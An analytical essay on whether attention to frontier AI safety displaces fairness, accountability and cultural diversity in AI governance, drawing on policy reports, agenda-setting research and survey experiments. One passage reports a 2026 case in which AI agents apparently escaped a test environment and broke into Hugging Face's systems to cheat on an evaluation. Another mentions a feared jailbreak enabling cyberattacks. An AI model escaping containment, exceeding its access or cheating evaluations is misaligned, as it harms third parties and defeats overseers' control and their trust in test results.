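# Does AI Safety Crowd Out Ethics, Fairness and Cultural Diversity in AI Governance?

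## What the claim is and what its terms mean

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and international agreements by which governments and others steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Its agendas have limited room. Critics say that debate about the safety of advanced AI, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or whether people could lose control of it, now takes up too much of that room and pushes aside accountability, transparency, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and cultural diversity. One example is the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research that the countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit agreed to produce, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) has eight pages on bias, between a section on reliability and one on loss of control. The *International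 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) omits the section on bias.

They explained that the 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high and careful analysis is most useful. They also meant it to complement the work of other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, that consider rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the subjects the report no longer covers. The report still covers some social harms, with sections on labour markets and human autonomy and a discussion of sexual images that people make of others without consent.

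Bias lost its place in this one document, but that doesn't establish that safety crowded it out. Crowding out means that one concern causes another to receive less attention, money, text or institutional power than it otherwise would have. To show that, one would have to know whether Bengio's team would have kept the bias section had there been less to write about cyberattacks and pathogens, and whether the UN panel picks the subject up. A topic's share of attention can also fall while the amount it receives rises. If one summit holds four sessions, two of them on fairness, and the next holds twelve, three of them on fairness, the share falls from a half to a quarter even though the number of fairness sessions rises from two to three.

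Organisations were still making this complaint in 2026. In May, CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition that works on free expression and privacy, made a joint submission to the UN's dialogue on AI governance. CCG and GNI (2026) asked the UN to extend "AI safety" beyond frontier risks such as nuclear and biosecurity, and to stress the experience of vulnerable people in the Global Majority (the peoples and countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East). In July, the Brazilian organisation Data Privacy Brasil held a panel in Geneva on the premise that digital harms, inclusion and human rights "have featured less" in global governance spaces, according to *How can we articulate Global AI Governance with Human Rights* (2026) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

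### Safety, ethics and the frontier

CCG and GNI were asking for a wider meaning of "safety", which already has a broad and a narrow sense in AI policy. In the broad sense, AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm of any kind. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the 2023 founding paper of a state body that tests AI models, uses this broad sense. Its definition covers deliberate and accidental harms, whether physical, psychological, social or economic, and whether they affect one person or the whole world. In the narrow sense, which is common in policy debate, AI safety means preventing catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

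The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini call these the Safety Conception and the Catastrophic Conception in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). They argue that many researchers say they use the broad sense but use the narrow one in their work. As evidence, they quote how people in the field describe it. For example, researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined their subject with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". Because the quotations are hand-picked, they show that influential people use the narrow sense, but not how common that usage is.

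The claim that safety crowds out fairness makes sense only if "safety" has its narrow meaning. In the broad sense, testing for racial bias is safety work, so fairness is part of safety. A field cannot crowd out part of itself, though one part could still crowd out another. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the broad sense partly because it would bring people who research bias and people who research catastrophe into the same policy conversations.

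Even a wider definition of safety would not cover every question about AI, because some questions, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede, are not about reducing harm. Examples include who may use AI to exercise power over people, and by what right; whether a company owes someone an explanation of a decision even if the explanation prevents no future harm; and what justice requires for a person whom a system has already injured. Much of accountability and some of transparency concern questions of this kind, so a government could adopt the broadest available definition of safety and still neglect both.

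AI ethics is work on fairness, accountability, transparency and rights in how AI is made and used, and it mostly concerns harms that already occur. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that when a system goes wrong, safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers look at the social arrangements that the system reproduces at scale.

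Neither "safety" nor "ethics" is a neutral label. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that concern for people in the distant future is also an ethical position, and that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing isn't a safety issue for the people it affects. They also think the division into two camps is a caricature. Many researchers hold views from both, and people who share a label disagree about whether recent systems are a real advance and whether developers should release powerful models openly.

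Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government called the term contested and let its institute also examine narrow, single-purpose systems with a high potential for harm. The boundary matters because much of what AI ethics studies, such as a scoring tool in a welfare office, is not frontier AI. But a focus on general-purpose AI does not by itself exclude fairness. Much of the evidence on bias that Bengio assembled in 2025 concerned general-purpose systems, including chatbots and image generators. A further decision to cover only emerging risks excluded the subject in 2026.

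### The dispute of 2023

Researchers had argued about these priorities for years before the argument reached the newspapers in March 2023, with an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The signatories asked whether society should let machines flood it with propaganda, automate away all the jobs and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter has 31,810 signatures.

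The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger language models. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's co-authors, criticised the letter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". On 31 March, all four listed authors responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that the letter steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way. They named the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulation requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and making builders accountable for what their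 products produce.

The two texts' demands are more similar than their tone suggests. The letter's signatories also wanted independent audits, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to identify synthetic media. Gebru and colleagues said they agreed with several of the recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. This objection is about the share of attention the recommendations received. Their objection about the treatment of data workers and the taking of artists' work goes further, because the letter doesn't mention either issue.

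On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that figures such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, along with more than 350 others. Extinction is the extreme case of existential risk, which also includes any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harms that people around the world already feel. The organisers' preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people were discussing a broad range of urgent AI risks but found it hard to voice concern about the most severe. The organisers therefore believed that extinction was the neglected subject,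 which is roughly what Gebru and colleagues believed about exploited workers.

Through this exchange, the critics came to argue that talk of existential risk from AI draws attention and resources away from the harms AI causes today. This is now known as the distraction argument.

### The five values

In 2023 Gebru and colleagues asked mainly for transparency and accountability. Critics now defend a longer list that relies on human rights law, and many of them want a rights-based approach, meaning governance that starts from people's legal rights and means of redress rather than from the properties of a model.

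Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for what an AI system does and remedy any harm it causes. Gebru and colleagues insist that responsibility lies with those who build the systems and never with the "artifacts" themselves. They count artists, whose work companies have used without consent to train generative systems, among the people most affected by AI.

Bengio and colleagues define two kinds of transparency. Algorithmic transparency is how far people can know what shaped an AI system's output. Institutional transparency is how much organisations disclose about such things as their training data, safety measures and decision-making. Companies do poorly at disclosure. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which compares companies' conduct, found that only about 10% of them meet global expectations for AI governance and that none publish assessments of AI's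 impact on human rights, according to Digital Watch's *AI That Empowers Safety Growth and Social Inclusion in Action*.

Freedom of expression covers speaking, receiving information and forming one's own opinions. Online platforms use AI to moderate what users post, and the OSCE, a security organisation of European, Central Asian and North American states, warns that this can lead to censorship and the removal of too many posts. AI can also bias the information people receive. Bengio reports a study in which one AI system gave more conservative answers in languages that people associate with conservative societies, and more liberal answers in languages of more progressive societies. Some evidence suggests that a biased system can shift its users' political opinions, though how much is unclear.

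Non-discrimination is the value with the most familiar examples. Models that screen job applicants' CVs have often favoured White women's names over Black women's. In some tests, however, Hispanic or Black men fared worst, and Bengio calls the evidence on people with several marginalised identities inconclusive. Researchers have also found that language models respond differently to African American Vernacular English than to standard American English.

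Cultural diversity means the presence and fair treatment of different languages, cultures and traditions, both in AI systems and among those who set the rules. MMLU, one of the most widely used tests of language models, is centred on the United States, so a model can score well on it and still do badly elsewhere. Most sign-language datasets record American Sign Language, which limits what ChatGPT can do with Arabic Sign Language. In the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), a group of governments asked for systems that preserve linguistic and cultural diversity, beginning with the training data.

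On who makes the rules, Chinasa Okolo said when opening a webinar at Brookings (2025), a Washington research institute, that accounts of AI safety often put Western perspectives and technical risk first. However, a body can draw members from many countries and still leave out subjects such as bias. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines, nominated advisers to the 2026 safety report that dropped bias.

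### What could be displaced, and how one would know

When critics say that safety displaces ethics, fairness and cultural diversity, they may be talking about attention, about people and money, about the wording of official texts, or about the mandates of institutions. Each needs its own evidence, because a loss in one does not imply a loss in the others.

Attention is what the public, journalists and officials think and talk about. Surveys and counts of press articles can measure it, and experiments can isolate what causes it to change. In such an experiment, researchers show some randomly chosen people a warning about extinction, show others something else, and then ask everyone how much they worry about bias. Attention can grow more easily than the other three, since someone who starts to worry about one danger of AI may well start to worry about the rest.

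People and money are less elastic, as no foundation can spend the same pound twice. The evidence here consists of grants, budgets, staff numbers and publication records. In July 2023, *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) observed that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harms from current systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. The timing is consistent with the critics' account, but also with ordinary cost-cutting. Only evidence that companies moved money or posts from one kind of work to the other would distinguish the two explanations. The co-authorship records that Roytburg and Miller analysed can show how separate the two research communities are, but not whether one grows at the other's expense, since separate communities can both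 grow. Bristow and colleagues note that people in this debate also disagree about whether the money is a fixed sum.

Anyone can compare successive drafts or editions of an official text to see how its wording changed, but the changes can be hard to interpret. A word may disappear because another body has taken over the subject, or remain in a declaration that nobody acts on. Older texts also stay in place, so UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the ethics of AI does not lapse when a later summit leaves out its themes.

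A mandate is what an institution may or must do, as shown by its statutes, its founding papers and the work its staff carry out. In 2023 the UK government planned for its AI Safety Institute to test models for biased outputs, effects on democracy and systemic discrimination, as well as for loss of control. The body is now the AI Security Institute, and its stated mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That mission could include discrimination or leave it out, so one has to look at what the institute tests. The new name also suggests that concern about AI safety is not the only possible reason for dropping fairness from an institution's work. A government preoccupied with national security, winning an industrial race or cutting regulation could do so without any prompting from people who fear extinction.

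## Arguments that safety displaces other concerns, and the replies

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics usually make the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, where they leave some of its steps unstated. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out as two premises and a conclusion. They worked from sources such as an editorial in *Nature*, a blog post by David Thorstad and remarks by Timnit Gebru, one of the authors of the Stochastic Parrots statement. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

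- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy and argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders write legislative proposals about future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does distract them.

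The reasoning is valid, so the dispute is over whether the premises are true, and both depend on facts. Each of the first premise's four parts claims that something happened and that talk of existential risk caused it. The second premise assumes that attention, money and legislative time are so scarce that spending them on future harms leaves less for present ones. A critic needs to defend only one part of the first premise, such as the claim that lawmakers are writing bills about the wrong systems, to have an argument.

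Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the increase. They think ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the alarm, and they add that investors' money could also pay for work on present harms. They grant that executives are prominent in AI policy, but attribute this to the power and resources that executives already had. Tobacco and energy executives were once just as prominent, even though they typically played risks down.

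People who dispute this displacement point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. These cases show that politicians can act on present harms while other people are talking about extinction, but not how much more they would have done without that talk. The examples are also limited to 2023 and 2024.

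Swoboda's team conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. Much of their evidence consists of individual cases, and one member, Risto Uuk, is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. Still, critics who claim that attention to safety causes neglect of other concerns have the burden of showing it, and those the team discuss offer little evidence.

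They are more cautious about the second premise. They argue that attention isn't always zero-sum, citing data Grunewald gathered in 2023, but accept that there could be *some* distraction even if it is not *significant*. In their example of a real trade-off, a person worried about present harms might want developers to clean bias and toxic language out of training data, while a person with a certain picture of existential risk might consider that ineffective and want the effort spent elsewhere.

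### Limited agendas

The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treated public attention as a scarce resource, which suggests how attention to one danger could reduce attention to another. They argued that the media and other public arenas have finite "carrying capacities", so social problems, and the people who promote them, compete for places. A problem needs sustained drama to keep its place, and success in one arena helps it grow in others because the arenas influence one another.

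On this model, journalists give more space to a warning about extinction than to a faulty scoring tool in a welfare office because the warning is more dramatic. Officials read the coverage and schedule a hearing, which leads to more coverage. If total news space and hearing time stay the same, other issues get less of both.

*Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) turned the idea into a zero-sum theory of agenda-setting, the process by which issues gain the attention of the public and of governments. Zhu follows issues through the agendas of interest groups, the media, the audience, individual policymakers and the government as a whole, which have room for progressively fewer issues. An American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes and had room for 12 to 15 stories. Poll respondents who could name as many important problems as they liked named no more than four or five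 on average. Psychologists call the emotional version of this limit the "finite pool of worry", which experiments can test directly.

To test the theory, Zhu tracked Americans' concern about the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession from June 1990 to April 1991. The data came from 16 national polls and from counts of stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on three networks' evening news. For an issue with a single rival, the model is:

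ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

P is the share of the public who consider the issue the country's most important problem, and Q is the share who choose a rival issue. M is the amount of news about the issue, and N is the amount about the rival. ΔP is the change in P from one week to the next, and the variables on the right side of the equation are measured in the earlier week. The first term represents recruitment, when people switch from the rival to the issue because of news about the issue. The second represents defection, when people leave the issue because of news about the rival. The constants b and c give the strength of each effect.

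The deficit and the war competed as Zhu had predicted. Deficit news drew public attention away from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990. War news drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and again as American forces built up in the Gulf. News about the war or the deficit, however, increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the damage to the economy. Zhu counts four of the six relationships in the data as competitive, but only two of those four are statistically significant.

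The exception matters here because warnings about catastrophe and complaints about bias often concern the same companies and even the same models. If reporters connect the two, as they connected the war with the recession, news about one could raise concern about the other. In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, Peng and Zhu (2022) examined American polls from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues essentially competed for a place on the public agenda throughout that period. However, issues of postmaterialist values, such as self-expression and quality of life, were more likely to reinforce each other, while issues of material security were more likely to compete. Human survival is a matter of security and discrimination is arguably a postmaterialist issue, so it's hard to predict from these findings how concern about one would affect concern about the other.

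The main reply to the zero-sum theory is that agendas can grow. In *The Great Broadening*, Jones, Theriault and Whyman describe how the US federal government moved into one policy area after another from the late 1950s through the 1970s, taking up issues it had left to the states, local governments or civil society.

Climate change is a closer parallel because it rose within environmental politics much as catastrophic risk has risen within AI policy. Critics complained that it was pushing out older causes such as biodiversity. In *Paving the way or crowding out?*, Boscarino (2015) counted the issues that eight large American environmental groups listed on their websites between 1998 and 2013. She expected to find crowding out, but five of the groups listed significantly more issues after making climate change a priority, and the other three showed no significant change. The Natural Resources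 Defense Council's average rose from 10 issues to 14.6.

A website list is a weak measure, because a group can list an issue and do little about it. Access to politicians may also follow a different pattern. Boscarino quotes a British lobbyist who said in 2009 that environmentalists could get a meeting with the prime minister about climate change, but not even one with the environment secretary about biodiversity.

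Whether limited room forces a choice between safety and other concerns depends on the agenda. A government can create a new department and a newspaper can add pages to its website, but a two-day summit has a fixed number of hours, so the time a minister spends there on pathogens leaves less for welfare algorithms.

### Risk as a property of the model

Fairness could drop off the agenda even when there is room for it, if the people in charge define AI risk in a way that excludes it. None of the four effects that Swoboda and colleagues list covers this possibility.

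In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that safety displaces other concerns when people treat risk as an objective property of an AI model. Controlling the risk then means measuring what the model can do and adding technical safeguards, so responsibility falls to those who can do this, the frontier laboratories and the experts who evaluate their systems. Measuring a model doesn't show who authorised its use on benefit claimants or what a wrongly refused claimant is owed, so such questions get little attention.

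They illustrate this with two events from 2026. In June, Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the US government soon issued an export-control directive that led the company to suspend access. Officials were concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, that could make the models usable for cyberattacks. Discussion centred on capabilities and risk thresholds, although the government had set out no clear process or standard of evidence for its order. It later lifted the order.

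A few weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation. News organisations wrote about a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". Independent investigators considered governance outside their scope, but they described several human decisions about design and configuration that had contributed to the incident. OpenAI also acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed in May that an agent from the experiment was using the internet.

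The Hugging Face case supports Domino and Weedon's argument well, because people had made identifiable choices and the early coverage was mostly about the machine. The Anthropic case is weaker evidence that safety displaces other concerns, because it was the government that lacked accountability, and it justified its order by national security. Safety did not visibly displace concerns about discrimination or free expression in either case.

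Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Safety* (2024). He suggests that people ordinarily call a system safe when nothing unexpected or undesirable *visibly* happens. He then imagines an applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that correlate with her race or gender. Quality control may not catch this, because nobody told the system to look for such correlations. The system hasn't been hacked either. If it gives no reasons for the rejection, the applicant has no proof to support a complaint and may not even suspect anything, so the developer can go on calling the system safe.

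Deepak P. argues that protecting her requires more transparency than safety policy usually demands. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which are openness about code and training data, openness about the objectives developers build in, such as profit or efficiency, and a justification for each decision. Biden's executive order required developers to share safety results with the government, which is not any of these three kinds. Deepak P.'s complaint that safety debates hardly mention transparency was fairer in early 2024 than it is now, since Bengio's 2025 safety report, for instance, discusses it.

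Lazar and Nelson had already criticised the technical approach in 2023, but on different grounds. They thought it inadequate even for limiting the dangers of advanced AI, and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. In their view, attention to institutions would improve safety work as well as ethics.

The usual reply is that many of the same measures serve both safety and the other concerns. An outside auditor with access to a model, its training data and a record of its decisions could check whether it helps people make pathogens and whether it turns down women more often than men. A duty to report incidents could cover both a cyberattack and a wave of wrongful benefit refusals. The causes of harm overlap too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions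 for the same reason, which is that developers trained them on text containing both. If so, filtering that text helps with both problems, contrary to the trade-off that Swoboda and colleagues describe. The disagreement depends on which catastrophe one fears. Filtering may keep bomb-making instructions out of a model, but it may do little about a system that pursues goals of its own.

How much a shared measure helps also depends on its wording. If a law defines an "incident" as mass casualties or the theft of a model, it doesn't require anyone to report wrongful refusals. If audit results go only to a security agency, the applicant Deepak P. describes can't use them in court.

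### What companies gain from distant risks

Some critics think companies encourage this narrow view of risk because it suits them. Unlike future harms, present harms have victims who can sue and regulators who can impose fines. An executive who warns about a superhuman system in the next decade looks responsible, makes the company's technology sound powerful, and shifts the conversation to rules that would apply only later. Deepak P. fears that the label "safe AI" will serve as a "veneer" for profitable systems that discriminate or underpay people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly worry that if safety concerns only future catastrophes, developers can talk about it freely while resisting effective regulation, a practice others call safety-washing.

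Companies also publish their own schemes for classifying risk, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Domino and Weedon argue that these can work as "cultural capture", influencing which risks the rest of society thinks important. This can happen even when a company is sincere. Its staff may write the framework for their own use, and officials may then adopt its vocabulary because it is the most developed one available.

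Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies follow such a strategy. Telling the public that a product might end humanity is a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened voters and politicians may well demand immediate regulation. They also find little sign that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images in 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. The same year, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which a company trying to draw attention to those risks would be unlikely to do.

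Neither example is conclusive. Pichai was dealing with a public embarrassment, and his response doesn't reveal what Google asks of legislators in private. People in the industry have also argued the opposite. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserve full attention and was sceptical of speculation about future capabilities. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential risk at the 2023 summit. Companies evidently disagree about which risks they want governments to discuss, and some may prefer to talk about present harms because that makes strict rules for frontier models seem unnecessary. The best evidence of motive would be lobbying records showing that the same company supports rules on future catastrophe and opposes liability for present injuries.

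### Broad and narrow definitions of safety

If a narrow definition of safety hides fairness concerns, one remedy is the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend. They conclude from it that laboratories should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, that the two kinds of research should appear at the same conferences, and that safety funders should be open to projects that don't claim to prevent a catastrophe. Otherwise, they argue, some useful work is excluded before anyone has compared its merits with those of other work.

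Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that safety research is already broad. They say that tying it to existential risk may exclude researchers who come to safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. They searched databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed up citations from influential papers, and reviewed 383 papers. The most common subject was how systems handle noisy or unusual data. Papers that directly discuss existential risk fell within the rarest of the review's eight risk categories.

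This shows that much research labelled as safety has little to do with extinction, but it is less reassuring for people who care about fairness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", so they were bound to find a lot of engineering on reliability, and a classifier that handles noisy data well may still discriminate. They also excluded papers on very specific applications, which could rule out a study of, say, one country's benefits system. Because they left out online forums and most work that wasn't peer reviewed, they probably undercounted research on catastrophe as well.

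People who worry most about catastrophe have the opposite fear, that a broad definition of safety will dilute their work. If both insulting chatbots and engineered pandemics count as safety problems, a funder can spend its whole safety budget on the chatbots. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would lose only its *automatic* priority, and would still come first if it prevents more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't, and that giving it priority was therefore a mistake.

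The answer assumes that funders can compare the two fairly, which is difficult. Researchers studying biased hiring can cite applicants and rejection rates. Those studying loss of control have to rely on disputed estimates of how likely the disaster is, so funders may undervalue their work even if it is worth more. A protected budget for preventing catastrophe guards against this. By the same reasoning, accountability and redress may need protection too, since their value doesn't lie only in preventing harm.

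Advocates of fairness also have a reason to be wary of the broad definition. *Ascendant Public Opinion* (Egan, Konisky and Mullin, 2022) shows that when people present a new concern as an instance of a broader issue, it can come to dominate how the public thinks about that issue. American news about the environment has focused increasingly on climate change, which now shapes how Americans think about the environment in general. The environmental groups that Boscarino studied kept their other campaigns but changed the arguments for them. By 2013, the Natural Resources Defense Council prominently mentioned the climate in five of its six other priorities. The British politician Zac Goldsmith recalled that campaigners had come to speak of forests as "sticks of carbon". Under a broad definition of AI safety, bias might likewise remain a listed concern but attract interest mainly as an early sign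 of misaligned superintelligence. Concern about bias could also come to shape how people think about AI safety.

### Three tests of crowding out

Suppose a forum's agenda grows from 10 items to 20 after its members take up frontier risks, while the number of fairness items rises from 5 to 6. The share of fairness items falls from 50% to 30%, even though there are more of them. Whether safety helped or hurt fairness depends on how many fairness items there would have been if the members had never taken up frontier risks, which nobody can observe.

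| Invented agenda | All items | Fairness items | Fairness share | Effect of safety on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 5 | 50% | |
| After | 20 | 6 | 30% | |
| Without safety, if the forum would have stayed the same | 10 | 5 | 50% | One item gained |
| Without safety, if fairness was already expanding | 14 | 8 | 57% | Two items lost |

In the third row, safety brought ministers and money to the forum, and fairness benefited a little. In the fourth, the number of fairness items rose to six but had been on course to reach eight. Crowding out can therefore occur even when the number of fairness items rises.

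The same problem appears in the accounts of the Environmental Defense Fund, one of Boscarino's eight groups. In the late 1990s the group spent $6.1 million of its $18.7 million programme budget on climate change. In 2013 it spent more than $47 million out of $101 million. The share spent on other issues fell from about two-thirds to just over half, but the amount rose from $12.6 million to about $54 million, before adjusting for inflation. If the budget had grown by the same amount and kept its old proportions, the other issues would have received about $68 million, or about $14 million more. But one donor gave the group over $40 million for climate work between 2005 and 2009. The group might not have received much of that money without climate change, in which case the other issues lost less than $14 million, or nothing.

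The first test of crowding out is whether a concern received less than it probably would have without the focus on safety. One can estimate what it would have received from the earlier trend, from a similar body that didn't take up safety, or from a plan that officials abandoned.

The second test is whether the loss came after safety gained prominence, and soon enough for that to have caused it. Deepak P. offers an example. In the EU's first draft of its AI Act, in April 2021, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people and appeared beside health and fundamental rights. In December 2023, shortly after the first AI safety summit, the European Parliament announced a deal to ensure that AI "is safe, respects fundamental rights and democracy". He infers that safety as a property of the software had taken priority over the safety of people. The timing fits, but he is comparing a legal draft with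 a press release, and the press release mentions fundamental rights in the same sentence. To pass the first test, he would need to show that the final law gives people less protection than they would otherwise have had.

The third test is that no other cause, such as security policy, industrial competition or deregulation, explains the loss better. It helps to check whether safety also suffered setbacks at the same time. When Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, he said it could burden California's AI companies and hinder innovation. If a governor rejects a bill on algorithmic discrimination for the same reason, concern for industry explains both decisions, so safety did not displace fairness.

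## Experiments and surveys on public and expert concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about extinction risk from AI makes people worry less about the harms it causes today. They ran the experiment three times in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

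Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first study, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. They balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, but that doesn't make the samples representative of either country.

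In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read five about the harms AI causes now, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep tone and political slant the same across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They came to think that this "capability" question mixed up how probable an outcome is with how serious it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. In the third study they asked all three questions.

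The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they also calculated a stricter, adjusted P.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
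|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
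| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Ratings of immediate risks also rose in six of the seven estimates, although only the estimate from the first study remains significant after adjustment. These ratings should have fallen if the distraction argument held for individual readers.

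The exception is the second study's result on impact, a fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Its adjusted P of 0.051 is just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05, but this is a weak reason to dismiss the fall, because the adjustment reduces false positives at the expense of making distraction harder to detect. A better reason is that the third study, which was larger and used the same question, found a slight rise. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points.

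The strength of the null result depends on its precision. The published effects and P values can be used to estimate 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well. On the third study's ten-point scales, these run from about −0.2 to +0.4 for impact, −0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood and −0.1 to +0.4 for capability. This suggests that five headlines are unlikely to lower concern about immediate risks by much more than a fifth of a point, but it doesn't rule out a smaller fall. The second study's interval for impact runs from about −0.7 to −0.1.

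The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write that they "do not find consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Participants in all groups thought immediate risks were more likely than existential risks, and that AI was more capable of causing the immediate ones. They rated the impact of both about the same.

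The experiments' design limits what these results can show about the critics' claim. Participants read five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers have seen such headlines for years, and the effect of that longer exposure could be larger or could wear off. The control group had also lived through the same coverage since 2023, so the experiments measure the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably already heard the warning.

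The control group also read nothing, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about present harms. Comparing the people who read about extinction with those who read about present harms would test the effect of that replacement.

Finally, participants rated each risk separately, so they could rate them all highly. Officials who have room for only one issue in a bill or budget face a choice more like the one in Zhu's polls, where each respondent counted towards a single problem.

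### Worry and attention

According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. According to a rival hypothesis, affect generalization, worry about one threat spreads to others. Concern about immediate risks rose in Hoes and Gilardi's first study, which fits affect generalization better.

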